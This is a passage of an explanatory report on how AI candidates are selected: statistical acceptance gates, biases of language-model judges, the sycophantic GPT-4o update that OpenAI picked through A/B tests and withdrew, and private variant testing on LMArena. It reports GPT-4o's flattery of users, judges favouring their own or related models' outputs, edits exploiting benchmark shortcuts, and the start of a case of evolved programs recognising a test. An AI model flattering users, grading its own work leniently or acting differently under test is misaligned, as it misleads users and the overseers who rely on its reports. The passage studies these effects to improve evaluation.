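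The logs show a likely reason that 16 attempts per task helped. With one attempt per task, an ordinary candidate sometimes scored 80% by luck and became the incumbent. Later candidates could not beat that score, and progress stopped within four rounds. But 16 attempts per task require 16 times as many validation runs. Zhou and colleagues simulated a rule that needs fewer runs, under which a candidate must win twice to be accepted. It reduced the acceptance of unchanged copies from 24–41% to 6–17%, and kept 55–94% of the edits that truly solved two more validation tasks.

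A selector could also measure the agent's behaviour during an attempt, for example how often its checks produce error messages that it can see. Zeng and colleagues found that this measure varied much less between attempts than passing or failing the task did, with a variance 13 to 57 times lower. Low noise helps only if the real differences between candidates are not just as small and the measure is related to success. That relation can't be assumed, because the skills that Zhou and colleagues studied were full of instructions to check the work, yet the agents solved no more tasks. Zeng and colleagues recommend these measures for diagnosis and not for selection.

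### PACE: betting on each candidate

A gate can also stop a test early when a candidate is clearly better. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) does this with a betting game.

1. Start with a stake of 1. The candidate and the incumbent answer the same questions.
2. Ignore questions that both get right or both get wrong.
3. If only the candidate is right, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, halve it.
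4. Accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the questions run out first, keep the incumbent.

If the two are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely and the stake stays at 1 on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the gate checks. A candidate without a loss needs eight wins to be accepted, and with one loss it needs ten.

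ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 models that evolved their own prompts. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and deleting it was the only large improvement available. A rule that kept every edit that raised the score accepted about three edits per run, of which 30–42% did not help. PACE accepted only the deletion and needed about 18% fewer evaluations. When no real improvement was available, the simple rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run.

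The test misses small gains. On the 18 validation tasks that Zeng and colleagues used, with one attempt each, a candidate could pass only by solving at least eight tasks that the incumbent fails and failing none that it solves, a gain of 44 percentage points. More questions do not always help, because with these multipliers the stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the questions on which the two differ. If the candidate is truly 3.4 percentage points better and the two differ on a fifth of all questions, it wins only 58.5% of those, and the stake tends to shrink. Smaller bets would solve this, but the test would then take about 1,000 questions on average.

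The 1-in-20 limit also applies to each decision separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could accept up to five on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) limits the risk for a whole run by allowing less error for each new edit, which makes later improvements harder to accept. ZayxShawn found that a similar correction could reject even the large planted improvement.

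*SAGE* uses a similar comparison on shared questions and also limits how many previously solved questions an edit may break. It raised the final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. But its largest gains were on LiveMathematicianBench and a version of OfficeQA, and Zeng and colleagues found shortcuts in the released evaluations for both. A statistical gate doesn't protect against shortcuts, because an edit that exploits one corrects many answers and breaks few, so it passes more easily than most real improvements.

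## Language models as the judge

SAGE and PACE both require a way to check whether each answer is right, and many tasks don't have one. Medical advice and descriptions of photographs, for example, have no single correct wording to check against. Sometimes a true score exists but isn't available to the selector, as when an agent shops for a customer and gets no feedback on whether it bought the right thing. In these cases, developers often use a language model as the judge. The judges in the skill experiments did no better than chance, but most of those skills probably differed very little. On easier comparisons, judges agree with people and answer keys much more often.

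### From verdicts to a ranking

Judges usually give their verdicts in one of three ways.

- In pointwise rating, the judge reads one answer and gives it a number. A candidate's selection score is its average over all the questions.
- In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The wins become a win rate or an Elo or Bradley-Terry rating.
- With a rubric, the judge decides whether an answer meets each item on a list of criteria. The score is the share of criteria met, sometimes weighted. HealthBench, a test of medical advice, has 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 conversations.

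Pairwise comparison takes the most computation. Rating ten candidates on 1,000 questions takes 10,000 verdicts, but comparing every pair in both orders takes 90,000. *JudgeSQL* (Bai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation for a judge that picks the best of many database queries. Earlier tournaments compared even queries that return the same result, which wastes verdicts and adds randomness. The *JudgeSQL* method combines the judge's preferences with the generator's confidence in each query, and it took less computation and was more accurate than comparing every pair twice. It chooses among one model's outputs, but a selector comparing two checkpoints could also skip questions on which they give the same answer.

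How far to trust the verdicts depends on the task. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, which records human preferences, the judges agreed with people 79–85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance can't alone explain a drop this large. With three equally likely verdicts (first, second or tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which the 79–85% figure leaves out. Ties matter for a selector because near-ties are common among similar candidates.

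On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so developers need to test a judge on the kind of task it will judge.

### Choosing among late checkpoints

Checkpoint selection is the simplest use of a judge, because it involves one choice and no further search. In their study of image-reading models, Xu and colleagues spent more effort only where a cheaper test had left the result unclear:

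1. The judge rates each checkpoint's answers alone, and the clearly weaker checkpoints drop out.
2. For each question, the judge ranks the answers of four to six remaining checkpoints side by side. Each checkpoint earns points for its place, which the selector averages over all the questions.
3. If the leaders are still close, the judge compares them two at a time.
4. People check a small number of cases that remain uncertain.

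The selector decides whether a result is clear by drawing many random subsets of the questions and counting how often one checkpoint beats the other. If that checkpoint wins on near 50% of the subsets, the pair goes to the next stage.

Side-by-side ranking helps because it widens the measured gaps between checkpoints. One checkpoint's win rate against another was 52% with pointwise scores and 60% with side-by-side ranking. On a subset of 500 questions, a checkpoint with a true win rate of 52% will appear to be the worse of the two about one time in six, while one with a true win rate of 60% almost never will. Pointwise scores also tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In one example, every checkpoint answered as if it could read a table that was illegible even to people, and the judge gave two of these answers 0.92 and 0.88. In side-by-side ranking, it placed the more cautious descriptions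 higher.

Better questions also helped. Many of the original images contained illegible text, so neither people nor the judge could tell a correct answer from an invented one. After Xu and colleagues removed those images, two checkpoints swapped places between subsets 11.2% of the time, down from 32.5%.

They also replaced the average score with one that penalises bad answers more heavily:

S = P50 − β(P50 − P20) + γ(P80 − P50)

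P50 is the median score, and P20 and P80 are the scores that 20% and 80% of answers fall below. Suppose two checkpoints both have a median of 0.8 and a P80 of 0.9, but the first has a P20 of 0.7 and the second has a P20 of 0.4. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the first scores 0.77 and the second 0.62. This formula raised the stability of the ranking from 0.76 to 0.85.

Nearly all of these tests measure consistency, not correctness. Xu and colleagues state that the full method agreed best with people, but they give no figure.

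### JET: a judge that learns from known rewards

Developing a judge on tasks where the true score is known can make it more accurate. *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) did this for WebShop, a simulated online store with over a million products. An agent receives a request, buys a product, and gets a reward from 0 to 1 based on how well the product fits the request.

1. A coding model rewrites the judge for 20 rounds. The judge is a program that extracts evidence from the record of a shopping trip, asks a language model to assess it and adjusts the resulting score. Its selection score is how closely it predicts the known rewards on 500 clothing tasks, and another 300 tasks decide which version to keep.
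2. Teng and colleagues freeze this judge.
3. The coding model then rewrites the agent's program for 40 rounds, using 500 tasks from other departments, such as garden and beauty products. The true rewards are hidden. A new program replaces the incumbent only if the judge gives it a higher average score.
4. The coding model reads the judge's scores and written diagnoses before each rewrite, including those of rejected programs.

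The searches in the table started from a simple program with a reward of about 0.31. In self-selection, the coding model scored its own programs. The fixed-rubric judge used a rubric that had not been tuned on known rewards.

| Selector | Reward on the search tasks | Reward on new tasks | New tasks solved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | 0.614 | 0.626 | 24.8% |
| Fixed rubric | 0.697 | 0.701 | 37.2% |
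| Evolved judge | 0.780 | 0.792 | 50.6% |

The coding model gave the programs it selected an average score of 0.78, far above their true reward of 0.61. The evolved judge was much more accurate, giving the programs it selected an average score of 0.75 when their true reward was 0.78.

Each figure is an average of only five searches. The evolved judge's lead over the fixed rubric is about 2.5 standard errors on the search tasks and 3.4 on the new ones. However, in a second series with the same data and search procedure, searches with an evolved judge averaged 0.698, about the same as the fixed rubric in the first series. The second series had no fixed-rubric searches, so the size of the lead is uncertain. When the searches started from a program already tuned on clothing tasks, the lead was 0.036, about one standard error.

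### Most of the gain comes from the candidates

The evolved judge may have done better than the fixed rubric because it chose the final program more accurately or because it led the search to better programs. Teng and colleagues saved every program, so they could measure both effects. The best programs in the fixed-rubric searches had an average reward of 0.705, and the programs the rubric chose averaged 0.697. A perfect final choice would have gained only 0.008, or about 10% of the 0.083 gap between the two judges. The rest of the gap came from better programs in the evolved judge's searches.

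The judge affects later programs by selecting the incumbent and by providing diagnoses that guide the coding model's fixes. In one task, the agent had to buy an ivory and blue rug of a certain size for under $130. It bought the right rug in the wrong size for $100, which earned a true reward of 0.83. The fixed-rubric judge correctly flagged the size but also wrongly flagged the price, and gave a score of 0.32. The evolved judge gave 0.83 and flagged only the size. Feedback from the fixed-rubric judge could have led the coding model to change how the agent handles prices, which already worked.

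Choices during the search were also less reliable than the final ones. When the fixed-rubric judge chose among the programs its own searches had produced, it missed the best one in 17 of 40 rounds on average, while the evolved judge never missed it when choosing among the same programs. The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from better incumbents and how much from better diagnoses. In the second series, removing the diagnoses lowered the average from 0.698 to 0.658, a difference that could be chance. The quality of the judge as a whole mattered far more. With the unevolved judge, the searches ended at 0.281, slightly below the reward of the usual starting program. Improving only that judge's written instructions raised the result to 0.551.

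The harm from an inaccurate judge is clearer in a second task, PushT, in which a program pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The evolved judge learned to calculate the true score exactly from the block's position. Searches with this judge reached 77% coverage of the target on average, compared with 62% for searches with the fixed rubric. Even a perfect judge didn't lead to full coverage, so the remaining limit was the coding model's ability to write better programs.

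The WebShop judge's code predicted rewards just as accurately with its language model switched off. This suggests that much of what the judge learned was ordinary scoring rules for shopping, which would be useless if the reward worked differently. The judge also overrated complete failures, giving purchases worth nothing an average of 0.30 to 0.40, while the fixed rubric gave them 0.15. Such purchases were rare, but a longer search could come to favour programs that fail in ways the judge doesn't detect.

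### The order of the answers

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues gave each judge every pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins departed from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also one of the most consistent judges when it repeated the same comparison, because it kept making the same mistake.

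In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) as both judges and candidates. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. Random error can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time would change its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma's rate was 78.8%, about the rate expected of a judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer 88% of the time.

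Other judges favour the second answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in both orders, it chose the second position both times in 794 cases and the first both times in one. Norman and colleagues had found only a small position bias in the same model on MT-Bench, so a judge that seems fair on one task may not be fair on another. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, as they are with late checkpoints.

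Over repeated rounds, the bias helps whichever candidate the pipeline puts in the favoured position. Suppose two models are equally good, and the judge picks the first answer 55% of the time, close to the median bias in Norman's study. Over 400 questions, the model shown first wins a majority about 97% of the time. If the incumbent is always shown first, an equally good challenger will almost never replace it. If the incumbent is always shown second, the selector will replace it nearly every round, sometimes with a slightly worse model.

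The standard correction for order bias is to ask the judge to compare each pair of answers in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie. This cancels the bias, but it doubles the number of judgments and discards any real preference the judge had on those questions. With Gemma as the judge, only about a fifth of the comparisons would still count. A judge that rarely reverses its verdict is therefore better than a biased judge with a correction.

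### Length

Early judges often preferred longer answers, but this seems to have become a much smaller problem. For all 21 of Norman's judges, the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011. At that level, an answer one standard deviation longer than usual would win only about half a percentage point more often.

Norman and colleagues caution that they used one set of instructions and one measure of length, so the preference for longer answers could return under a different rubric. Even a small preference could make answers longer over many rounds, because adding questions reduces the noise but not the advantage of longer answers. The usual correction is to adjust win rates statistically for length. Li, Sun and colleagues note in *Preference Leakage* (2025) that AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model, does this and is much less sensitive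 to length than the first version.

### Preference for related models

Judges also favour answers from their own model family. Because some families give better answers than others, Awuni and colleagues compared the support each family's answers got from their own family's judge with the support they got from the other three judges. Answers got an average of 6.7 percentage points more support from their own family's judge, with a range of 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. The advantage was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers is misleading. That comparison gave Qwen's judge a 16-point preference for its own family and Yi's judge none, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different measure, the typical gap between neighbouring models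 in the top ten was only about 1 point.

Judges may favor related models partly because their text is familiar. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability per token to a related model's answer as to an unrelated model's. Accounting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%, though the judge could also have good reason to rate familiar text highly.

Objective criteria do not remove a judge's preference for its own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether code passed specific tests, and compared the verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. It made few errors overall, which makes the ratio look dramatic, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups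 of similar difficulty. For most other judges, it was about 2 or less. On HealthBench, self-preference gave GPT-5 an advantage of about 4 points out of 100, and gave Gemma 3 4B, a small model, nearly 11. Two Llama judges were harder on their own answers than on those of unrelated models.

Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. A rubric helps more. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with rubrics or pointwise ratings than with pairwise comparison. The trade-off is that pairwise comparison was the most consistent method for choosing checkpoints.

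The bias matters less when all the candidates are checkpoints from one training run, because they belong to the same family and most of the advantage should cancel out. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports the same preference in image-reading judges, but in Xu's study it would have affected all the checkpoints about equally. When candidates come from different families, or when a model judges its own revisions, repeated selection would favour text that resembles the judge's own. Pombal and colleagues expect this to make training plateau and degenerate sooner, but they did not test it.

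The best-tested correction for self-preference is a panel of judges from different model families. In Pombal's experiments, a majority vote of five judges reduced it without eliminating it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. The panel has to be balanced, because Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one judge related to one of the two candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

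### Leakage through training data

A candidate can also resemble the judge because it learned from the judge's writing. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained small models on each set of answers, and then used the three large models as judges.

The leakage score is the percentage by which a small model's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under two judges, its own teacher and the rival's. For small models trained on either GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers, the score was 23.6%. If a model's average win rate is 50%, this score means it wins about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other. The effect varied a lot and was close to zero when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

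The score fell to 8.9% when the judge was another model in the teacher's series, and to 2.8% when it came from an older series. Training on pairs of answers ranked by the teacher gave a score of 5.2%, far lower than training to copy the teacher's answers. Leakage increased with the amount of teacher-written data, and no amount was small enough to be safe.

In a selection loop, leakage favours candidates trained on the most text from the judge or related models. For example, if a developer compares several mixtures of training data and the judge wrote some of the data, the selector will tend to choose the mixture with the most of the judge's writing. The effect can grow if the winning model writes more data for the next round.

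Leakage is harder to notice than ordinary self-preference. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three groups apart 82% of the time, mostly, it seems, from style and format. Li and colleagues tested several corrections on comparisons that people had already judged. Without correction, GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related model's answer more often than it wrongly rejected one, by 17.8 points. Changing the judge's instructions or paraphrasing the answers did not reduce this gap, while asking the judge to reason step by step reduced it to 15.6. Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set worked best, reducing it to 7.3. Using a judge unrelated to the training data avoids much of the problem, but developers don't always know what a model learned from.

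### Judging newer models

A frozen judge may also fall behind the models it judges. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each comparison paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. The older models solved 17–26% of the competition mathematics problems, and the newer ones 42–50%.

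All nine combinations of judge model and training method did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Almost all the judges trained on newer answers did better on those than on the older ones, so the drop is not simply due to newer answers being harder to judge. Retraining on newer answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On older answers, the retrained judges did about as well as the originals, with changes between −3.3 and +2.1 points.

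New questions often reduced a judge's accuracy more than answers from new models did. Accuracy was up to 10 points lower on questions that had not appeared in the judge's training, even when the answers came from the same models. A judge that has seen the validation questions can therefore look more accurate than it would be on new ones.

These judges were small models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, trained specifically to judge. A large general model may become outdated differently. Newer large models seem to judge difficult answers better. On JudgeBench, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4.

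### Freezing or updating the judge

Freezing a judge keeps scores comparable across rounds, so scores cannot rise because the judge became more lenient. It also prevents the candidates from influencing the judge. But developers can freeze a judge only if they control its weights. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes change hosted models without notice.

JET's searches show that a frozen judge can stay useful for 40 rounds while the candidates improve a great deal. However, the judge's average error rose from 0.117 on new clothing tasks to 0.168 on programs from the fixed-rubric searches and 0.184 on programs from its own searches. The first increase probably comes from the change of department. The second could mean that the search had begun to find programs the judge scores inaccurately, although the two groups of programs also differed in quality.

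Updating the judge corrects for changes in the candidates, but it requires new examples with reliable labels, for which Singh and colleagues had answer keys. If the labels come from the judge or a related model, the update could strengthen the preferences it should correct. Scores from before and after an update are also not comparable, so the updated judge must rescore the incumbent before comparing it with another challenger.

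A reasonable compromise is to freeze the judge during each search and update it between searches. Singh and colleagues found that updating a judge doesn't require training a new one from scratch. When they continued training three old judges on newer answers, two came within a point of judges trained only on newer answers, and the third was 3.3 points behind.

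## User preference as the selector: GPT-4o and LMArena

Developers can ask a model's users, rather than an AI judge, which version of the model is better. Users bring their own questions, and there are enough users to reveal small differences between versions. But they react to how an answer seems at the time, and often can't tell whether it is correct. OpenAI relied on users' reactions when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025, and withdrew the update within days. LMArena, a public website where people vote on answers from unnamed models, offers many developers a similar test.

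### How OpenAI chose the April 2025 update

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose it.

1. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes.
2. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety.
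3. It ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. The standout was a version that staff called HH.
4. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.
5. OpenAI released HH anyway.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) explains what each test covered. Sycophancy here means flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they are right.

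| Test | What it measured | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | How the model feels in conversation | Slightly off |
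| Sycophancy evaluation | – | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI weighed good scores against the subjective impressions of a few experts and sided with the users who had tried the model, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI and three of its employees gave different accounts of how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

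OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

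Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back to an older version would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding. So even a perfect comparison of HH with GG would have shown only whether HH flattered more than a model that already flattered too much.

### Separating the training from the choice

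OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

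So the flattery came from training. The A/B test was only used to select among finished versions, though it may have favored the one that flattered most. How much this selection contributed is unknown, because OpenAI has not published how much HH won by or how sycophantic the other finalists were. If all the finalists flattered users equally, choosing a different one would have made little difference.

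The A/B test was also a poor check on this training error. The new reward and the selection score both depended on what users liked, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on both. The puzzle checkers in Population-Based Post-Training had the same weakness. The expert testers used a different criterion and noticed the problem.

An average over all users can also hide serious harm to a few. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. A test group of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. A version that was much worse for those 70 could still win easily if the rest liked it slightly more.

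OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery, as the public reaction suggests. But the A/B test already measured whether people came back each day, and HH did well on that too. Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, but the finding is a reason to doubt that people who return often are benefiting.

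### LMArena: anonymous votes and private variants

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and changed its name to Arena in early 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. It uses the votes to compute a Bradley-Terry rating for each model. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

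The site also lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies try many variations before a release, and votes can influence "which models move forward". The votes therefore both rank public models and help developers choose among their own candidates.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of combining these two uses. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team found that a developer could test many variants privately and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image-reading models. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

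They could not see the private scores, so they showed only that the rules allowed Meta to publish its highest-scoring variant, not that it did so. Goedecke, a software engineer, recounts that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted publicly was tuned for chat, wrote long answers full of emojis and ranked second. The version that Meta released ranked 32nd. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference.

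### How much private testing helps

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain with a simulation, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. If the variants' scores follow a normal distribution, the first figure requires a standard deviation of 65 points and the second requires 27. The estimated gain depends almost entirely on the assumed standard deviation, as LMArena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7*.

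The researchers' experiments on the live site are more informative. They submitted the same checkpoint of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A 17-point gap gives the higher-scoring model a 52% chance of winning a vote against the other, and a 38-point gap gives it a 55% chance. Differences this small can move a model several places where the leaderboard is crowded.

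LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes the higher score benefits from the noise, an effect called selection optimism. If the intervals of about ±21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena's simulation found a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points from 27 copies.

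LMArena also argued that much of any gain from testing several variants would be real, since a benchmark is meant to find the variant that users prefer. This is a good argument for using votes to improve a model, but a weaker one for using the same votes to compare companies. A company that tries 27 variants and publishes the best one can overtake a rival that submitted only one, even if the rival's typical model is better.

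In its first public reply, LMArena stressed that it published a score only for the model a developer released. Willison objected that this did not address the problem, because developers could still use the scores to choose which variant to release.

### The rules after 2025

The main change, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, is that since September 2025 a model that a developer has tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" label after release until enough new votes arrive. These votes work like a confirmation set. As they accumulate, they reduce the effect of luck on the score, but they cannot correct for a model that suits the site's voters better than it suits other users.

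Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, also deals with the Llama 4 problem. A developer that gives the site early public access to a model must confirm in writing that it will release an identical one. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has tested the new version.

Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. The 2026 policy still lets developers test several variants, subject only to the site's capacity, and receive the results privately.

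### What users favour

Longer answers get more votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the leaderboard, added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model as extra variables to estimate how much each helps when the two AI models are otherwise equal. The coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, as is usual after normalisation, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of beating an equally good one, while the same increase in any one of the formatting features gives a chance below 51%.

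Adjusting for style changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The adjustment may go too far, because longer answers can also be better, for instance when they explain the reasoning. The taste for style seems to have lasted, since LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found fairly stable style effects between April and July 2025. By contrast, the 21 AI judges that Norman and colleagues tested showed almost no preference for length.

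Users also like enthusiasm. In an analysis from April 2025, Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. When Arena adjusted for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and the special version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking. An enthusiastic answer need not agree with the user, so this is only indirect evidence about sycophancy. The strongest evidence that users reward agreement is still the GPT-4o update, after which OpenAI concluded that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

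Human voters share some biases with AI judges. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new kind of comparison that offers users two answers partway through an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases.

### Preference as evidence of usefulness

Users' votes still contain information that other tests miss. A person who asks for help with a letter knows what the letter is for and may reasonably prefer the clearer or friendlier draft. Arena argues that communicating well is part of being useful and that the real danger is style that hides mistakes.

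In July 2026, Arena therefore started measuring mistakes directly. Software extracted 1.3 million checkable claims from about 130,000 pairs of answers, and search agents estimated how likely each claim was to be true. Models that users preferred were only slightly more accurate on average, and most of the top models lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives accuracy a 25% weight.

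Given the weak correlation, a selector that uses votes alone puts little pressure on models to be accurate, at least for claims that users can't easily check. That is a reason to use accuracy alongside preference, as a separate criterion or a minimum standard, rather than in place of it. A model can avoid every false claim by refusing to say anything informative, and users would rightly vote against it.

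### OpenAI's new release criteria

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would formally treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also added sycophancy evaluations to the release process, promised to give expert testers more weight, and planned to let volunteers test models early in some cases.

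These changes would have addressed the decision to release HH, and there is some evidence that later models were less sycophantic. The system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, reports that the main chat model scored 0.052 on OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The April test had not measured sycophancy. However, OpenAI had also changed how it trained the model, so it is unclear from these figures how much the new release criteria contributed.

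Later results concern a related problem, how models respond to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports that an October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory responses to such users by 65–80%. Outside researchers found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

The pressure to please users continued. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. GPT-4o remained available in ChatGPT until February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still OpenAI's most sycophantic model by the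 company's own scores when it was withdrawn.

### Does the chosen version become a parent?

In population-based training, the winner's weights go directly into the next round, but the weights of a chat model that wins an A/B test may not be used in the next version. OpenAI describes each major GPT-4o update as new post-training, which starts from a pre-trained base model, so the next version can start from the same base instead of from the released version. OpenAI has not said whether any later model started from HH or GG.

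A released version can still influence its successors in other ways. Developers may keep the training recipe that produced it. OpenAI's post-training also uses example answers written by existing models, so a later model could learn an earlier one's style by imitation. Users also rate the released version's answers, and those ratings can become rewards in the next round of training. How much each of these mattered for GPT-4o is not public.

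Arena provides a similar route because it shares conversations from private tests with the developers. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of such data by training a model on different mixtures. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show the same gain among human voters. The result still shows that a developer can train a model towards the selector's preferences without building on the weights of the winning variant.

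## Digital organisms that recognised the test: how selection spreads unscored traits

Flattery may have helped one version of GPT-4o win the A/B test, although OpenAI never asked for it when updating the model. Selection can spread any trait that helps candidates survive, including the ability to tell a test from normal operation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a clear example from an experiment with self-copying computer programs.

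### The organisms that stopped copying themselves

Charles Ofria, who ran the experiment, co-created Avida, a platform for studying evolution in software. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes Avida's organisms as small programs that copy themselves one instruction at a time. Organisms that perform tasks, such as adding two numbers, earn extra processor time, so they run faster and make more copies.

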